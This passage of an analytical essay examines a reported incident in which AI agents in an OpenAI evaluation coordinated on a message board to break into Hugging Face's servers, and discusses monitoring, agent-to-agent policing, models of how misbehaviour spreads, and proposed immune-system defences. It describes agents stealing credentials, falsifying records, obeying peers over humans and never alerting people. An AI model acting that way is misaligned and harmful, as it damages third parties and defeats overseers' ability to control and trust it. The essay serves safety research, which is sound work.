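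One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first obeyed. Judging by the name on the veto, the agent that issued it had also found the credentials for Hugging Face and the first way into its servers. So an agent may enforce one limit while breaking a much more important one, and a count of objections would overstate how restrained the agents were.

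No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One agent gave this reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

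A reporting channel might have helped the agents that saw no way to reach a person. Developers could test this easily by giving a random half of the agents in an evaluation a button that contacts a human and counting how many use it.

The agents were willing to police one another on the board's behalf. They developed rules for holding, vetoing and stopping work on shared projects. One agent waited for another that was missing, announced a countdown and replaced the missing agent's file only when nobody objected. After worries about impersonation, 19 agents posted cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages to prove who had sent them. When an agent that had promised to risk its own run in an experiment tried to delay, another pressed it to keep its word.

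Agents that can police one another won't necessarily enforce their developer's constraints. On the message board, agents mostly enforced the rules of a joint project to cheat. Boyd and Richerson's work on punishment would lead us to expect this, since enforcement can stabilise almost any rule.

There was also little free riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. Hamilton's rule would predict such generosity among close relatives, and about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

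The incident is therefore evidence about restraint among agents of the same lineage in one evaluation. No rival lineage invaded, and no lineage gained copies or market share from the attack. Agents from five competing coding lineages would have less in common with a hoarder from the sixth, and their developers would have a commercial reason to want the hoarder reported.

The figures faintly suggest that an agent's model affected whether it joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR collected by searching for use of the board. If it accounts for 5 percent of 700 attackers, or 35, then roughly three in ten of its agents joined, compared with six in ten for the research model. METR did not make this comparison, and the percentages are rounded. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents may also have been running at different times, so the gap could easily have nothing to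 do with restraint.

The conditions were also unusually favourable to misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were running under reduced safeguards. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been through training that rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which could explain why they took assignments from strangers so readily. So we shouldn't assume that 90 percent of deployed agents would join in.

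People hesitated too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack.

### Access, speed and authority

An AI system willing to police others may still be unable to help because of its own constraints. Hugging Face needed AI agents to analyse the more than 17,000 actions the attackers had taken. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines.

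METR's investigators hit similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. A constraint that makes a lineage safer can therefore make it worse at policing others. The obvious remedy is to arrange for trusted defenders to have access to a less restricted model before an incident, but that model must then be kept from people who would misuse it.

Checking at this depth is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit on 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, and OpenAI had to raise the investigators' usage limit tenfold. Few coding jobs could absorb that cost. It is more practical to have a cheap monitor read everything and pass on a few suspicious cases, as Hugging Face's did, but then the whole defence depends on the cheap monitor not missing the cases that matter.

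An AI system that polices another needs some power over it, even if it has seen everything the other did. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) sets out a framework called Promise Theory, in which an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour and the receiver of a message decides whether to accept it. On this view, an order to stop is only a request unless the sender controls something the target needs. Vetoes on the message board worked because agents chose to respect them, whereas Hugging Face could enforce its decision because it owned the servers and could cancel the stolen credentials.

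It also had to act within hours. The agents found their first way into Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on July 11 and could run their own programs there by about 16:00. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity. METR's timeline suggests that luck also helped. A large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12 for reasons METR couldn't determine.

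An AI that polices other AIs may act too late if it must wait for a person's approval, but letting it act without approval gives it the sort of access that a power-seeking lineage would want. A sensible compromise is to let it take small, reversible steps alone, such as suspending a password for an hour, and to leave deletion and permanent exclusion to people.

### When policers become recruits

So far the restrained agents have been policers or bystanders. But they could also become hoarders by reading hoarding agents' messages or notes in shared memory, or by being trained on text those agents wrote. Each conversion adds a hoarder and may remove a policer.

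The spread of behaviour between agents can be described with the equations that epidemiologists use for infections. Let *x* be the share of agents that hoard. While hoarders are rare, each converts *β* restrained agents per period on average, and people find and restore a fraction *γ* of the hoarders. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *βx*(1 − *x*) − *γx*

When hoarding is rare, it spreads if *β* is greater than *γ*, and the share of agents that hoard settles at 1 − *γ*/*β*. With *β* = 0.30 and *γ* = 0.20, one third of the agents end up hoarding. If people restored more than 30 percent of hoarders per period, the behaviour would die out.

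The outcome is worse if the restrained agents do the restoring themselves. The removal rate then falls to *γ*(1 − *x*) as agents change sides, and the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = (*β* − *γ*)*x*(1 − *x*)

With the same figures, hoarding spreads from 1 percent of agents to half in about 46 periods and eventually takes over completely, instead of stopping at a third. Early on, the two cases look almost the same, so an observer who saw policing slow the spread could not tell whether hoarding would eventually stop spreading.

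Conversion can also spread a behaviour through a market in which the lineage it came from would fail. In the earlier model of a market that polices itself, hoarders fail below a threshold of 50 percent. If each hoarder also converts 0.06 restrained agents per period while hoarders are rare, the threshold falls to 30 percent. If each converts more than 0.15, there is no threshold, and hoarding spreads from a single agent even as policing shrinks the sixth lineage.

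Written messages add a further difficulty because they outlast the agents that wrote them. Suppose that each period, notes in a shared code base convert 5 percent of restrained agents to hoarding, regardless of how many hoarders there are, and people restore 20 percent of hoarders to restraint. The share of agents that hoard then settles at 20 percent. If people restored every hoarder at once but left the notes in place, 14 percent of the agents would be hoarding again after five periods.

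OpenAI erased the messages once, but that was not enough because the agents kept reinventing ways to leave them. On July 6, after the agents' heavy use of the repository had caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which wiped the board that earlier agents had been using. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on July 7, and by 17:00 the next day agents were leaving one another messages again. The agent that started the main board a few hours later didn't know that any other board existed.

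The attack then spread quickly. When an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part. Starting at about 06:00 on July 11, that share rose above 90 percent. Even if the rise lasted until 16:00, the odds that an agent was taking part grew by about 43 percent an hour. In the infection model, people would have had to turn back about 30 percent of the participants every hour to keep pace with the spread.

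That figure is only a rough guide, since a single post could reach hundreds of readers and news of a way in changed what everyone stood to gain. It is also unclear how much persuasion took place, because nearly all the agents shared the same weights and many already wanted to cheat. The board may have persuaded them or only given them an opportunity. To find out which, OpenAI would have to run the same agents with the same access to Hugging Face but no way to communicate.

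Some new behaviours did not spread at first. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. Like lineages, behaviours can die out by chance while they are rare. The method for falsifying records became popular only after one agent posted it with ready-made code, although at least three others had done something similar earlier.

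Laboratory work suggests the same. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a few planted entries in an agent's memory changed its choice of tools more than 70 percent of the time. It also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on "thought viruses", which pass misaligned behaviour from one agent to others in a group. To use such results in the infection model, we would need to know how many other agents each affected agent affects in turn. A high success rate against one agent gives only part of *β*, because the behaviour dies out if affected agents rarely pass it on.

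### Immune systems for AI agents

Shen and colleagues propose to build defences into the agents themselves. The six layers of their design range from secure hardware and isolation, through fixed rules and adaptive defences, to audits of messages between agents. In the outermost layer, agents share "vaccines" against known attacks. A vaccine can be a rule, such as a list of permitted tools, or a small change to the model's internal workings. Rules are easier to inspect and undo, but Shen and colleagues expect internal changes to be harder to get round.

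The paper lists four contributions: an architecture, a classification of attacks and defences, a framework for updating the defences, and an argument that immunity is distinct from alignment. The proposal is useful for identifying where defences could go, but none of these contributions is an experimental result, so it is not evidence that the defences would work.

One of its proposed measures, the "Ecological Order Coefficient", would fail when it was most needed, because it would be higher for a group made up entirely of hoarders than for a group with only a few. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of the agents' health scores to their average. If healthy agents score 1 and agents converted to hoarding score 0.2, the coefficient is 0.74 when a tenth of the agents are converted. When all of them are converted, it is a perfect 1, because every agent has the same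 score.

The "Autoimmunity Rate", which measures how often the defences interfere with agents that have done nothing wrong, is a much better idea. In a market of 10,000 agents with 100 hoarders, a monitor that flags 90 percent of hoarders and 5 percent of the rest would flag 90 hoarders and 495 restrained agents. Shutting down every flagged agent would therefore remove more than five times as many restrained agents as hoarders. Shen and colleagues leave this measure as an open problem for the field.

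Shared vaccines are attractive because they would let every agent learn from one attack. But they would also give all the agents a common source of instructions, and a lineage that captured that source could convert the whole market at once. Humans should therefore control what goes into it.

Parts of such a system have faced a real attack, with mixed results. Hugging Face's AI monitor worked, but OpenAI's isolation failed in several ways through one piece of software, because the repository that supplied the agents' tools also carried their messages and gave them a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that security controls must be independent of one another, as the arithmetic of the body's layered defences would suggest.

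### Where the comparison with cancer breaks down

Natural selection shaped the body's defences over hundreds of millions of years, and no population of AI systems has been through anything similar. Unless a developer rewards agents for reporting others that hoard resources, training gives them no reason to do so, and rewards for finishing tasks may teach them to ignore the hoarding.

A damaged cell that destroys itself protects the body. In the OpenAI evaluation, one agent instead helped the others cheat by volunteering for a test that appears to have ended its run permanently. The agents were as closely related as the cells of a body, but their cooperation didn't serve the company that ran them. High relatedness protects a body because all its cells depend on the same eggs or sperm to pass on their genes, while copies of a model have no such tie to the people who deploy them.

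Immune cells can recognise some mutant cells from their surface, but an agent that joined the attack could have exactly the same weights as one that refused. Checking the weights would not have told them apart, so an AI system policing others has to judge what they do, and they can hide their actions or falsify the record.

Cancer is also a poor guide to how agents convert one another, and infectious disease is a closer comparison. A tumour grows mainly because its own cells divide, whereas one agent can change another's behaviour with a sentence.

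Evolution's failure to eliminate cancer doesn't show that nobody can keep a large population of AI agents free of defectors, because unlike natural selection, developers can plan. They can design defences before they release an agent, stop every copy at once and restore an earlier version, none of which a body can do with its cells.

Developers could also test this in advance by placing a known hoarder among restrained agents from several lineages, in an isolated market with its own servers and customers. They could count how many agents notice the hoarder, how many report it and how many join in, then repeat the trial with more hoarders until the defences fail.
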